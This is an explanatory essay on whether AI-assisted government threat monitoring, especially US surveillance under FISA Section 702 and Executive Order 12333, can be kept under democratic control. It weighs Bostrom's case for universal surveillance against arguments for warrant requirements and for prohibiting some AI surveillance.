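# Can AI monitoring for threats be kept under democratic control?

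## How threat monitoring works and what it means to control it

In threat monitoring, a state collects and searches communications and other personal records to find people who may be planning serious harm, such as a terrorist attack. Traditionally, the police start with a named suspect and listen to that person's telephone calls. In mass threat detection, an agency instead searches data about a whole population to find the few people who may be dangerous, most of whom it could not have named beforehand.

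Agencies have long held enough data to attempt this, but have never had enough staff to read it. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can read nearly all of it. The law has barely begun to respond, even in the United States, which has the fullest public record. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* reports that Congress has not addressed the use of AI in the country's best-known warrantless surveillance programme, and that anything the supervising court has decided about it remains classified. Whether an elected government can keep such a system within limits depends a good deal on where in the process the limits apply and who enforces them.

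### The stages of monitoring

Suppose a pharmacist in Ohio emails her cousin, who works for a shipping firm in Izmir: "Uncle wants it delivered before the holiday. Don't ring the house." The message can pass through six stages, in which an agency collects it, stores it, searches for it, analyses it, shares its findings and acts against somebody. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment on British interception, divided the process into four stages. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) explains that the judges held that the intrusion on privacy grows as the process advances. They therefore asked for "end-to-end safeguards", since a check at interception does little about what happens afterwards.

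Monitoring starts with collection, and how hard that is depends on the legal route the agency uses. The strictest route is a warrant, which is permission from an independent judge, given beforehand and for stated reasons, to search a particular person or place. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created something close to a warrant for spying inside the country. The government applies to the FISA Court, a secret court of eleven federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the government must show probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the account or telephone in question. Americans can be targeted as agents of a foreign power.

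The government would hardly ever go to that trouble for the cousin in Izmir, because Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual order. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want and how they will collect it, and the FISA Court approves or rejects the certification and procedures. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then pick the targets themselves. The NSA must record why it believes that the cousin's email address, or "selector", belongs to a foreigner abroad who probably has, receives or passes on foreign intelligence information. Justice Department lawyers review the decision later. The cousin need not be suspected of anything. His email provider must then hand over his messages under what is officially called "downstream collection"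 (Fortune 2023). The pharmacist's email to him is collected too. The agencies call this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it takes in.

A third route, Executive Order 12333, avoids the courts. This presidential order governs American intelligence collection, mostly abroad, and permits bulk collection, which means gathering data without first naming a target. Just Security gives the example of SOMALGET, a programme under which the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for thirty days. If an agency is copying all the traffic at a foreign data centre and the pharmacist's email passes through it, the agency gets the email regardless of who her cousin is.

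The figures below come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes counts for the US agencies.

| | Individual FISA order | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an agency may target | Foreign powers and their agents, Americans included | Foreigners abroad | No named target needed |
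| What a judge decides | Probable cause for each target | Once a year, whether the procedures are lawful | Nothing |
| Bulk collection | No | No | Yes |
| Targets in 2025 | 606, of whom 49 were US persons | 349,823 | No public count |

A "US person" in these counts is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or one of certain American companies and associations.

Targeted and bulk collection differ in the order of the steps. A targeted system starts with a selector and collects only the communications that match it. A bulk system copies the whole stream, then applies selectors to the stored copy. ODNI insists that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, and in this sense that is right. But with close to 350,000 targets, the program still stores an enormous number of messages from correspondents whom nobody chose to target. The word "targeted" describes how a message got into the database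 and gives little indication of how many bystanders' messages are there too.

Once data is stored, minimisation rules limit how long an agency may keep information about its own country's people, who may see their names and how staff may search it. Under Section 702, the Attorney General adopts these rules and the FISA Court reviews them, while under Executive Order 12333 the executive branch writes and supervises its own. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, but they may keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence purpose. The pharmacist's email therefore sits in the database, classed as "unminimised" information until someone judges whether it contains foreign intelligence.

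A search of the stored data for information about an American is called a US-person query. No judge approves it in advance, but the person running it must have a specific factual basis for thinking it will turn up foreign intelligence. NSA lawyers approve such search terms before analysts use them on the content of messages. At the FBI, an employee writes a justification, a supervisor or attorney approves it, and the Justice Department audits the query within 180 days. ODNI counted 7,413 of these queries by the FBI in the year to November 2025, down from 57,094 two years earlier. These figures count distinct search terms, so one American with several email addresses and a passport number can account for ten queries in the count, while a term that the FBI uses fifty times counts once. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets.

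The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, calls these queries "backdoor searches". One of its directors, Goitein (2026), testified that agencies had repeatedly broken the rules, including by running baseless searches for protesters and journalists.

What the agency learns at the analysis stage depends heavily on its tools. A keyword search returns messages that contain a given word, name or address, and a search for "explosives" would miss the pharmacist's email. Contact chaining starts from one address and lists everyone in touch with it, then everyone in touch with those people. It would link the pharmacist to her cousin's business contacts without anyone reading her messages.

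A language model matches text by meaning. If an analyst asked it for messages that seem to arrange a secret delivery by a fixed date, it could return a woman's email and link it with a bank transfer, a flight and the movements of her phone, including records that the government had bought from commercial data brokers. Just Security gives the less sinister example of a request to find out who is organising a protest, which a model could answer by naming someone who never used the word "protest". Typing a name triggers the rules on US-person queries, but in this case nobody would have typed that person's name. The model may also be wrong, and the email may be about a surprise party. Analysts have internal directives to document their sources and to separate what they know from what they infer, but at this stage the decision belongs to the analyst and the agency.

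Separate rules limit how the NSA shares Americans' identities. Its reports usually mask them, using a phrase such as "a named U.S. person" instead. An official elsewhere who wants the name must ask, and only a designated NSA official may "unmask" it for a requester who needs to know. Even so, of the 4,043 Section 702 reports in 2025 that referred to a US person, 2,000 openly included at least one identity. The NSA also unmasked 24,487 identities on request, nearly twice the figure for 2024, though ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign cyber attacks on American infrastructure.

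The pharmacist can see any of this only when the government acts on it, and perhaps not even then. The FBI may open an investigation, or a lead may appear in an immigration case without its origin being disclosed. Investigators and prosecutors decide what to do, and an ordinary judge becomes involved only if they bring charges and rely on the material. In 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain FISA information, up from two in 2024. A defendant who receives such a notice can contest the surveillance, but almost no one else whose messages are in the database has occasion to do so.

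### The overseers

Since the people affected mostly cannot complain, oversight falls to bodies that can see secret material on their behalf. Of these bodies, only legislative committees are made up of elected members. In the United States, the main ones are the House and Senate intelligence committees. Twice a year, Congress gets reports on every breach of the Section 702 rules that the agencies or their reviewers have identified, but these reports leave out undetected breaches. Its strongest tool is legislation, because it can rewrite a surveillance power or let it expire.

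The advantage of court oversight is that agencies must obey the court. The FISA Court can end, change or narrow the government's authority under Section 702. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard the statute sets for information about Americans. It approved the certification in April, after the government amended the rules. The court's weakness is that it ordinarily hears only the government's side. It may appoint an outside expert to argue for privacy, but the person under surveillance does not appear.

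An inspector general audits and investigates a government department from the inside, with access to files and staff that outsiders would struggle to reach. Inspectors general can report what they find and recommend changes, but they cannot order them. In 2024, for example, Congress required the Justice Department's inspector general to examine how the FBI searches Section 702 data.

Watchdogs are specialist bodies outside the agency's chain of command. The American one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. The PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out in April as a staff report with a single board member on its title page. The staff concluded that the programme remains valuable and that compliance has improved. The reliability of those conclusions is disputed,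 as the headline of Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) suggests.

### Four tests of democratic control

Having overseers does not by itself amount to control. A monitoring power is under democratic control if it meets four conditions:

1. Public law: a published law authorises the power, and describes it well enough that a citizen could tell what the agency may do.
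2. Knowledge: independent overseers know how the agency really uses it.
3. Correction: when the agency breaks the rules, somebody with authority makes it stop and repair what it can.
4. Power to end: elected bodies can end the monitoring, and it then ends.

The first three have some basis in European human rights law. Neerhut and Hutson explain in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* that, after the 2021 judgment, national legislation must define how an independent body supervises compliance and how independent review takes place once the agency has used its powers. Democracy requires the fourth more than privacy does.

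Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. But under the statute, existing court orders remain valid until they run out, so agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Six days before the expiry, two Senate committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If the same monitoring continued under another authority, letting the statute expire would have done little to limit it.

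An invented case shows how a country can meet some of the tests and fail another. A parliament passes a public law that lets the security service search rail bookings for people planning attacks on trains. The law expires every three years, and when parliament let a similar law on ferry bookings lapse, the service stopped the searches and deleted the data. Whenever inspectors find an improper search, a judge orders the service to delete the results, and it does. But the inspectors see only a log that the service compiles itself, and for two years analysts have been looking up passengers bound for opposition rallies and recording the searches as "track safety". The country meets the tests of public law, correction and the power to end the programme, but fails on knowledge. That failure also weakens correction and the power to end the programme, because the judge can correct only what the inspectors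 find and parliament keeps renewing a programme it misunderstands.

### Where the answers differ

People who accept all four tests may still disagree about what to allow. Some think that certain threats could be so destructive, and so easy to prepare in private, that a state may have to monitor everyone. Others would let the state keep this power but require warrants and inspections. Still others want to ban it because they expect those safeguards to fail.

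The American fight over Section 702 is a narrower version of this, and it does not follow party lines. It is largely about whether officials should need a warrant before they search stored data for information about an American. The government regards such a search as a basic step in reviewing data it already lawfully holds. It says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Critics see the search as the point at which surveillance of a foreigner becomes surveillance of an American.

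Much of the debate is about facts, including how much legislators know when they vote, whether a secret court restrains the agencies that appear before it, whether a watchdog can outlast a government that dislikes its findings, and how many abuses would have come out without insiders willing to disclose them. Replacing the human reader with a machine raises further disagreements about whether rules built around typed names still bind, whether any detector can pick out a few plotters without also flagging many harmless people, and whether engineers, the company that supplies the model or even the model itself could impose a limit that the state could not remove.

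## The argument that some threats may require monitoring everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case for monitoring everyone. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn one so far because it has been lucky.

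His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

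The default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

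In his main example, Bostrom alters the history of nuclear weapons. After the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A few hundred of them, each destroying a city without any coordination, might be enough to ruin civilisation.

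The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it has to be to pose this kind of danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom also describes dangers that domestic monitoring would do little to reduce, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Stronger control at home might make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. The case for watching everyone therefore rests mainly on weapons that individuals or small groups could use.

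### Why deterrence would fail

Governments could try to suppress the dangerous knowledge, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments could also restrict the materials, which helps with plutonium but would not work for a weapon made from glass and batteries. Deterrence would fail against attackers who are prepared to die and so don't mind being caught, and arresting any who survived would come too late to save the city.

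Reducing the number of such people would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows in advance whether a future weapon would take one attacker, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the disaster only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. If the number required were equally likely to lie within any of six successive powers of ten, the chance of its falling in that range would be only about 5% (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05). Bostrom's rough guess is that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

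He considers halting all technological development unrealistic and extremely costly. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones could delay the danger but would not solve the problem if attack stayed easier than defence. The remaining option is preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of their staff. But these measures work only if somebody has guessed correctly where the danger will come from.

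### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian-sounding "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in spaces covered by other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

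The design includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities get the identifiable version only if at least ten of the citizens vote to investigate further.

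Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be monitored continuously for less than 1% of world GDP. He does not predict when, or whether, the cost will fall that far, but he thinks the system may soon become affordable. At $140 per person, he thinks it would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The tag would record everyone from the start, whereas surveillance under Section 702 begins with a foreign target. Encrypting messages would not protect them, because the tag's camera could record the screen.

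### What Bostrom claims

The Cherwell headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* gives the popular version of the argument. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two weaknesses in the world order and describes what a general ability to withstand a black ball would require. He also acknowledged "huge downsides".

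The paper supports Bostrom's account. It offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes, but Bostrom declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He also limits the purpose of the monitoring to suppressing acts that a very large supermajority strongly opposes.

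However, Bostrom leans further towards building the system when he considers timing. A dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. A government that wanted protection might therefore have to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. Bostrom admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key, but he replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so lower the overall risk.

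The argument also conflicts with the power of elected bodies to end monitoring. If a single malicious release could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without effective controls, including a state whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A parliament that voted to end monitoring would be using a power that democratic control requires, but other governments would have grounds to treat its country as a menace. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose the remedy on everyone else.

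### Whether a machine reader intrudes less

Monitoring everyone would be easier to accept if it were harmless for a machine to read people's communications. In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the NSA to listen in on some communications without court orders. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner responded in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers first sift the data for names, addresses and telephone numbers that may have intelligence value. In Posner's view, a computer is not a sentient being, so the intrusion begins when a person looks at the data.

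The philosopher Vincent Müller (2009) argues in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* that monitoring by machine breaches privacy either way. If the machine understands what it analyses, it has already breached privacy, and if it doesn't, a human has to complete the analysis and breaches privacy then. The second half of this argument is weaker than it seems, because the human may look only at what the machine has flagged, and most people's messages would still go unread.

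The first half matters more now than when Müller wrote it. Posner had in mind software that looked for names and numbers, whereas a language model can summarise the state of a marriage from a couple's emails. It is debatable whether the model understands the emails, but the practical effect may not depend on that. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that a watcher's intelligence matters because it determines what information gets flagged or kept. A smarter watcher, whether a person or a machine, takes in more information and subtler information. Bostrom himself worries that people may become guarded and conventional if they believe everything they do is recorded, which could happen even if no human ever looks at the records.

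In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel made a more careful case for monitoring by machine. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it, but will then see everything else inside. An accurate sniffer dog would let the officer learn only whether there is a bomb. Garfinkel suggests that software could likewise search the data and show officials only what it picked out, and that some cryptographic methods could let an agency search records without collecting them.

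He also thinks software may be easier to hold to account. An auditor can examine one program more easily than thousands of analysts, and can measure how often it is wrong, which hardly anyone does for a police officer's hunches. Software is also unlikely to look up an ex-girlfriend, which NSA employees did often enough to name the practice "LoveInt".

Much of Garfinkel's case depends on how closely the software resembles a sniffer dog, which is trained for one job and barks where the bag's owner can hear it. Officials who use a general-purpose model to look for bomb-makers can later ask it to look for strike organisers, without the knowledge of the people whose messages it reads. Accuracy is also a problem, because when plotters are very rare, even a good detector can flag mostly harmless people. The case is therefore much stronger for a narrow detector, whose purpose officials cannot quietly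 change, than for a system that interprets everything a person does.

### Milder remedies and a dangerous state

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Nielsen notes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The strength of Bostrom's argument therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

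Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are others. He nevertheless asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He finds it encouraging that existing systems have had little outside oversight, because this means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He is also surprised by how little harm the NSA and the big technology companies seem to have done, given how much they know. That impression is hard to rely on, because with so little oversight, outsiders can count only the abuses that come to light.

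A government could also respond to a new pathogen with vaccines or better masks, without monitoring anyone. If such defences worked well enough, devastation would not be extremely likely, so the pathogen would not be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. The need for preventive policing therefore follows largely from how he defines the threat, and the disagreement is over whether any technology will ever fit that definition.

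In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes two milder remedies to add to Bostrom's. The first is for researchers to map the space of possible technologies, so that governments know roughly where the black balls are before anyone draws one. Such a map might also help the people it is meant to stop, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. The second remedy is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people and resisting totalitarianism. Ćirković names the link between totalitarianism and radicalisation after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion.

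A novel is weak evidence for how real people become radicalised. But Ćirković raises the possibility that intrusive policing could create more of the people it exists to catch, which would undermine the whole scheme. Bostrom's calculation about halving the residual suggests that deradicalisation alone would not be enough, and Ćirković accepts that it might only buy time.

A more basic objection is that states cause catastrophes themselves. Some of the deadliest events of the twentieth century were purges and famines that governments inflicted on their own populations. A government able to stop every plot could also stop every revolt, and nothing in the design ensures that it would use this power only against mass murderers. Bostrom concedes part of this in his notes. Today a ruler who killed a large share of the population would risk rebellion and economic collapse, but an AI police force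 and robot workers could remove both risks. He adds that such a ruler might also have less reason to kill, since the police force would keep him in power, though this also means that citizens could not vote him out.

Given this objection, a fair comparison has to include the risk of catastrophe both with and without universal monitoring. The usual choice between privacy and security includes that risk only when there is no monitoring. It doesn't follow that the state is the greater danger. If a weapon made at a kitchen table really could kill billions, some people might reasonably prefer the risk of tyranny.

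### Monitoring the monitors

Bostrom's safeguard against abuse is to have AI and human supervisors watch the freedom officers. This could work well against an officer who spies on his former wife, because he would be breaking the rules and his superiors would have no reason to protect him.

It does much less about the superiors. Somebody decides what the software treats as suspicious, appoints the supervisors and receives their reports. If that person includes opposition meetings, the officers who review the footage will be following the rules, and the supervisors will find nothing wrong. The panel of 100 citizens has a similar weakness, because its members would vote only on clips that the software had already selected. Everybody would wear a tag, presumably including the head of government, but Bostrom does not explain who would review that feed or what they could do about what they saw.

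Automation may also remove an older check on rulers. A ruler who depends on thousands of officers has to worry that some will refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, but a system that needs fewer people leaves fewer who could do so. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) lists automated decision-making without human intervention among the features that set AI apart from earlier technologies of political power.

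Bostrom sketches a better answer than the supervisors. Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. He sees no fundamental barrier to building such a system, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. He also warns that a well-designed system might inspire others to build copies without the democratic safeguards.

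Those parties would find it hard to stay independent. Judges, legislators and inspectors would wear tags like everyone else, so the people they were supposed to restrain could have a recording of every private conversation they had about doing so.

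## The arguments for legal restraint and for prohibition

Bostrom's panopticon is hypothetical, but governments already run large monitoring systems. Most of the political argument is about whether the safeguards on these systems are good enough, need strengthening, or could never be enough.

### Defending the present safeguards

Adam Klein, who chaired the PCLOB until 2021, gave one of the fullest recent defences of Section 702 in his Senate testimony, *Review and Reform* (Klein 2026). He starts from the fact that much of the world's internet traffic touches the United States. A foreign spy may well use an American email service, so the government can collect his messages quickly and cheaply from inside the country. The spy has no rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, so Klein sees little sense in giving him the individual court review that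 an American suspect gets. Other democracies also collect at scale, and Klein cites a report that Germany's foreign intelligence service was copying 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at one exchange in Frankfurt.

Klein thinks several layers of rules protect Americans. Many of these rules come from a 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Every FBI search for an American now requires a written justification and is audited. The FBI's deputy director must also approve the most politically sensitive searches, and the FBI must tell congressional leaders when it searches for a member of Congress.

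The FBI made nearly 4 million searches for Americans in 2021 and 5,518 in 2024, according to Klein. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had implemented all the 2024 reforms to these searches and that reviewers were identifying substantially fewer violations. *Floor Remarks by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* puts compliance in the last public audit at 99%.

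Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, also trust much of this system. In March the Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2026) called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" foreign intelligence tool and said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 reforms. In June, Warner was alarmed that President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to run ODNI temporarily. But he worried less about Section 702 than about other secrets, because the programme "has a full audit trail", as he put it in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). That trail is useful, however, only if the people who read it are willing to act on it.

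Klein and the Republican senator John Cornyn both oppose making officials get a warrant to search data the government already holds. In the Congressional Record (2026), Cornyn compares this to making police officers get a warrant whenever they look in their own evidence locker. Klein objects on practical grounds that a search is most useful early on, when an agent knows little. In *Questions for the Record* (2026), Klein imagines an informant who tells the FBI about a young man who talks fervently about ISIS and shares videos about buying weapons. The agent can start making inquiries but lacks probable cause, so if he needed a warrant, he might never learn that the man had been in touch with an ISIS recruiter.

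Klein also gives real cases. In 2024 the FBI disclosed that a search had linked someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had already chosen targets and acquired the means to attack them, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks. Klein's other main example is the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. The government had collected emails from the gunman, Major Nidal Hasan, to the extremist cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, but investigators failed to search the database for a reply. Fort Hood is good evidence that searches matter but weaker evidence against warrants, since investigators missed the emails even though no warrant rule prevented a search.

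Klein would make Section 702 permanent, because an expiry date could let it lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. Congress could still repeal it, but only by passing a law that the president might veto. An expiry date gives Congress much stronger control, because the power ends if Congress does nothing.

### The case for going to a judge

Ron Wyden, the longest-serving member of either intelligence committee, and Mike Lee, a conservative Republican from Utah, lead the reformers in the Senate. The Brennan Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, share their main demand, which is a warrant requirement. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) writes that he has never heard a convincing national security argument against it.

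Reformers distrust safeguards that depend on who is in office. Dan Bongino, the FBI deputy director until early 2026, had to approve sensitive searches. Wyden writes that Bongino had often called for baseless investigations of his political opponents. Sensitive searches, which cover journalists, political candidates and activists, among others, more than tripled in 2025, and the FBI has not explained why. When the inspector general urged the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of the requests sent to the deputy director, including those he refused, it said this would "require additional resources". The rise does not prove abuse, but without a record of refusals it is hard to tell whether requiring the deputy director's approval limits these searches.

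The compliance figures are also incomplete. Goitein's *Review and Reform* (2026) reports that in August 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the FBI had been searching Section 702 data with a tool called an "advanced filter function". Goitein adds that the FBI did not follow the required procedures for these searches and that the government did not track or audit them. Nobody knows how many searches there were or how many broke the rules. Grassley's 99% can therefore cover only the searches that auditors could see.

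Much also depends on whether only intentional misuse counts as abuse. Klein accepts that the FBI has made improper searches but says nobody has documented deliberate abuse. The Brennan Center counts a baseless search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign as an abuse. An official who sincerely misread the rules would not have abused the system intentionally, but would still have searched for the donors without a valid basis.

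From 2018 to 2024, though, the law required the FBI to get a court order before looking at Americans' Section 702 data in a small class of criminal investigations, and Goitein's own evidence shows that the FBI never complied. Reformers who want a broader warrant rule would need some way to detect and punish violations, or the FBI could fail to comply with that rule too.

### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

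The reformers' main bill, which Lee, Wyden and their House allies introduced on 12 March 2026, would renew Section 702 for four years with new limits. Its central rule is in section 101 of the House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). Federal employees could not read the contents of messages that come back from a search about an American, or about anyone in the United States, unless one of these exceptions applied:

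- A court order, a warrant or an emergency authorisation already covers the person.
- Someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and there is no time to get an order.
- The person consents.
- The agency uses the material only to defend against cyber attacks.

An agency that relied on the imminent-threat or cyber exception would have to explain itself to the FISA Court and Congress within 14 days. If officials read material in breach of the rule, the government could not use it in court or any other official proceeding, though the Attorney General could personally approve its use to save a life or prevent serious injury.

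The bill restricts reading the results of a search but does not forbid the search itself. Wyden told the Senate that a shorter bill of his, which has a similar warrant rule, would not require a warrant to search metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). If the larger bill works the same way, the agent in Klein's example could see that the young man had written to the recruiter, and could use this to seek an order to read the messages. Klein's objection is stronger when the metadata reveals little, for instance when the recruiter uses an account that nobody has identified.

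The other main provisions reach well beyond Section 702:

| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Commercial data | Require a warrant before the federal government buys Americans' data from brokers |
| Location, browsing, search, chatbot and car records | Require federal law enforcement to get a warrant |
| Collection outside FISA | Extend the limits on searches for Americans to these programmes, which include those under Executive Order 12333 |
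| Reverse targeting | Forbid surveillance of a foreigner as a pretext for getting an American's data |
| Compelled help | Repeal a 2024 expansion of the companies and people that the government can order to assist |

*The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) describes the bill as the most comprehensive reform of surveillance law in nearly half a century. The bill's breadth addresses Goitein's worry that an agency blocked by one statute may use a looser authority or buy the data. However, its changes to ordinary criminal surveillance law apply only to federal agencies, so they would not bind state and local police.

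Klein would not ban purchases outright, because he thinks agencies sometimes have good reasons to buy data, such as to see what a hostile government could learn from the same records. He would rather regulate data brokers, whoever their customers are, and limit how agencies handle the most sensitive purchases. Regulating the brokers would also protect Americans from foreign buyers, which a ban on federal purchases would not do. But the government could still buy, without a judge's approval, any data that remained on sale.

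The bill defines a search as the use of "terms", by "manual or automated means", which includes searches by software. The rule also covers any search with a significant purpose of finding information about a person in the United States, even if nobody types a name. It is less clear how this would apply to a language model that reads every message and raises alerts when nobody has asked about a particular person.

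In April, Rep. Jim Himes offered a compromise amendment that would have required a court order before the FBI could see the results of searches about Americans, with exceptions for urgent threats, according to his office. The Brennan Center (2026) objected that the standard was much weaker than probable cause. It required only that a search be "reasonably likely" to succeed, which the government already interprets loosely. The centre also argued that a real warrant rule would give judges less work, because in most cases the government has nothing close to probable cause and would not apply.

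Both sides expect a warrant requirement to stop most of the FBI's access to Americans' messages, which is Klein's main reason for opposing it. The Brennan Center calls those searches fishing expeditions, while Klein thinks agents find the next attacker through some of them.

### The case for prohibiting some systems

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also wants a warrant rule and a ban on buying data to get around it. EFF goes further by opposing any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, as Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*.

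He gives two main reasons. The first is that privacy used to depend partly on how much work surveillance took. Following one person required a lot of effort, and nobody could reconstruct where someone had been years earlier. A language model could infer that a man belongs to a particular mosque from his visits to its website, his reactions to its posts and the location of his phone during prayers. It could do the same for everyone else in the city with little extra effort. The second reason is that secrecy hides errors. If a model wrongly links someone to a terrorist group, the public and lawmakers may never find out, and officials short of time may approve whatever the model produces.

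EFF does not oppose all government AI. Guariglia considers a narrow model that looks for flaws in critical infrastructure software less dangerous than a general one that compiles everything known about citizens. A warrant rule controls when an official may read a particular person's messages, but EFF worries that the system could profile everyone before any official had chosen a person to look at.

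Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly calls domestic mass surveillance with AI entirely illegitimate in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He suggests that the world should come to treat large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. In a statement the following month, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models, he warned that AI could assemble a picture of anyone's life from records that the government can already buy without a warrant.

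However, Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In the earlier example, his limit would protect the pharmacist in Ohio from a system that profiled all Americans, but it would do little for her cousin in Izmir. It is also hard to say how the limit should apply when an agency lets a model read all its foreign intelligence, because that includes many Americans' messages.

The European Union has put some bans into law. Article 5 of its AI Act (2024) prohibits several practices:

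- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits
- identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric features in real time, for law enforcement

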